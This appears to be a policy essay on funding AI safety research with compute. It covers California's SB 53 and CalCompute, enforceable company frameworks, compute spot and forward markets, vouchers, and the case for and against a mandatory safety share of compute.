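CalCompute's stated purpose is to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The group must aim to support research that benefits the public and to give more people access to computing. Safety is one of the four goals for AI, but the law's section on CalCompute reserves no computing time for safety research. In its summary of the law, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) lists CalCompute under "Innovation" and reporting of dangerous incidents under "Safety".

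The group has 14 unpaid members. Four come from universities, research institutions and national laboratories, four are experts in technology and AI, three represent labour organisations, and three represent the public interest, for example as ethicists or consumer advocates. No seat is reserved for a safety researcher, although one could qualify as an academic or an expert. The group must try to place CalCompute within the University of California.

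The group must deliver its report by 1 January 2027 and then dissolves. The report must estimate the cost, suggest funding sources, and recommend how to choose users and projects. This last part will matter most for safety researchers. The group could recommend a fixed share of compute for them, as it could for medicine or small companies, but the law doesn't require this.

The law leaves open who will pay for CalCompute. The section on CalCompute takes effect only if the state approves money for it, and even then it produces only a plan. The legislature would still have to find the money to build the cluster. If the University of California hosts the cluster, it may accept private donations, which could give AI companies some influence over a public resource. The law also requires CalCompute to have staff who can train and support its users, so it would offer more than access to chips.

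Some of California's public colleges are already setting up their own data centres and AI products without waiting for the plan, and both the University of California and the community colleges were discussing an expansion in November 2026 (Echelman, 2026, *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*). These projects may give the state useful experience, but they seem to be alternatives to commercial products like ChatGPT rather than clusters for safety experiments.

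### What the law asks of AI companies

SB 53 also requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing the models' risks, as does New York's RAISE Act. According to the Institute for Progress, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and American law does little to make companies publish how they divide their compute. Without that information, it would be hard to enforce a minimum share of compute for safety. The institute wants companies to publish it voluntarily but opposes a legal requirement.

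SB 53 could still make a voluntary compute promise enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. If a company's framework promised a share of compute for safety, California's attorney general could presumably sue the company for breaking that promise. OpenAI made its 20% promise in a blog post two years before the law existed.

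The penalty is small next to the cost of chips. Anthropic spends $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes, so a company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to free the GPUs. Companies may also leave numbers out of their frameworks because they could be penalized for missing them. The main benefit of including a number would be that prosecutors could demand an explanation if the company missed it.

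### Spot and forward markets

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead recommends a better financial market for compute, because buyers of large amounts often have to sign long contracts that academics and start-ups can't afford. The market would be modelled on the spot and forward markets for commodities. In a spot market, buyers purchase GPU time for immediate use, while in a forward contract they agree with the seller today on a price for GPU time provided later.

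Suppose that in January a researcher plans to use eight H100s for two weeks in October (2,688 GPU-hours) and signs a forward contract at an invented price of $2.10 an hour, or $5,645 in total. At the actual October 2026 transaction price of $2.74, the same time would cost $7,365, so the contract saves her $1,720. If the price had fallen to $1.50, she would have paid about $1,600 too much. Either way, she could put a definite figure in her grant application and know it would cover the experiment.

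She would also need a contract that delivers GPU time. Some futures, possibly including those that ICE and CME plan, pay only the difference between the agreed price and the market price, so she would still have to find eight available GPUs herself. Compute is also harder to trade than wheat or oil, because an H100 hour is worth more in a cluster with a fast network than on an isolated server. The market would therefore need standard descriptions for compute.

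Researchers would pay for their own compute in such a market, with no safety share to verify. Safety researchers could benefit from smaller minimum orders and steadier prices, but AI companies could use the same market to reserve chips months ahead. A market can also make prices clearer without increasing the supply of chips.

Governments can give researchers vouchers to spend at commercial clouds, as India does. Davies and Vipra think vouchers can help scientists and small companies, but warn that they may simply subsidise the dominant cloud companies. A government could reserve vouchers for safety projects. Vouchers would also suit economists who prefer giving people cash to giving them goods, since researchers could choose the hardware that fits their experiment.

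### Arguments over a compulsory share

The main argument for a compulsory share is that a voluntary one puts companies that give more at a disadvantage. If one developer gives a third of its chips to safety and its rivals give 5%, the rivals can release better models sooner. A law would apply the same requirement to all of them. The AI Futures Project adds that a percentage is harder for a government to abuse than a judgement about each company's risk, because officials have less room to punish a company they dislike.

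Companies might relabel ordinary product improvements as safety research, or count the chips they use for monitoring. Publication removes much of the reason to relabel capabilities research, but it does little about monitoring, which companies need anyway, so the law would have to say whether monitoring counts. Larger minimums would be easier to enforce. An audit accurate only to about six percentage points couldn't reliably enforce a 5% minimum, but it could show that a company had given safety 10% of its compute instead of 33%.

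**Much safety research also improves capabilities.** The AI Futures Project expects some of this even under its own rules. In its example, a company uses 25% of its compute for safety and has only 5% left for capabilities research. The safety work speeds up capabilities research as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective amount. Gan finds that a regulator can usually commit to a fixed share before knowing how well safety research works, but that this becomes much riskier if the research also advances capabilities. A government could exclude mixed projects, as the Center for AI Safety's cluster does, but then some of the most useful safety work would not count.

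**There may be too few researchers to use the chips.** In CSET's survey, AI researchers were more likely to say they needed people than compute, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had only about 25 members. A law that suddenly reserved a third of all compute might leave many GPUs idle or push companies into large experiments of little value. The share could start low and rise as teams grew, and companies could donate unused compute to universities. A few people can also use large amounts of compute by running AI agents. However, another of the AI Futures Project's options would limit companies to models at least nine months old for AI research. Without an exception for safety, that rule would stop safety researchers from using the best agents just as they received more chips.

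**A fixed compute share for safety may slow AI at the wrong time.** The AI Futures Project admits that most of the delay from its compute rules would come while models were still fairly weak, when extra time is worth less. It would eventually prefer to limit each company's risk, which would allow faster progress when the evidence of safety was good. Such a limit would require trustworthy risk assessors, who may take years to train, whereas a government could enforce a compute share much sooner. Foreign competitors might also catch up during the delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to do so if American development stopped completely, and a modest safety share would reduce the American lead by much less than that.

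**Public buyers would pay shortage prices.** By October 2026, a fixed budget bought roughly a quarter to a third fewer H100-hours than in January. Since chip production can't rise quickly, a government that rents GPUs during a shortage mostly takes them from other users and pushes prices up further. Requiring companies to reserve a share of their compute for safety avoids this at first, because it redirects chips they already have. But a company that has to reserve a quarter of its compute may rent replacements, which would raise prices for safety researchers outside the company. Those researchers would benefit overall only if enough of the reserved compute reached them, which is a good reason to let companies meet the requirement through donations.
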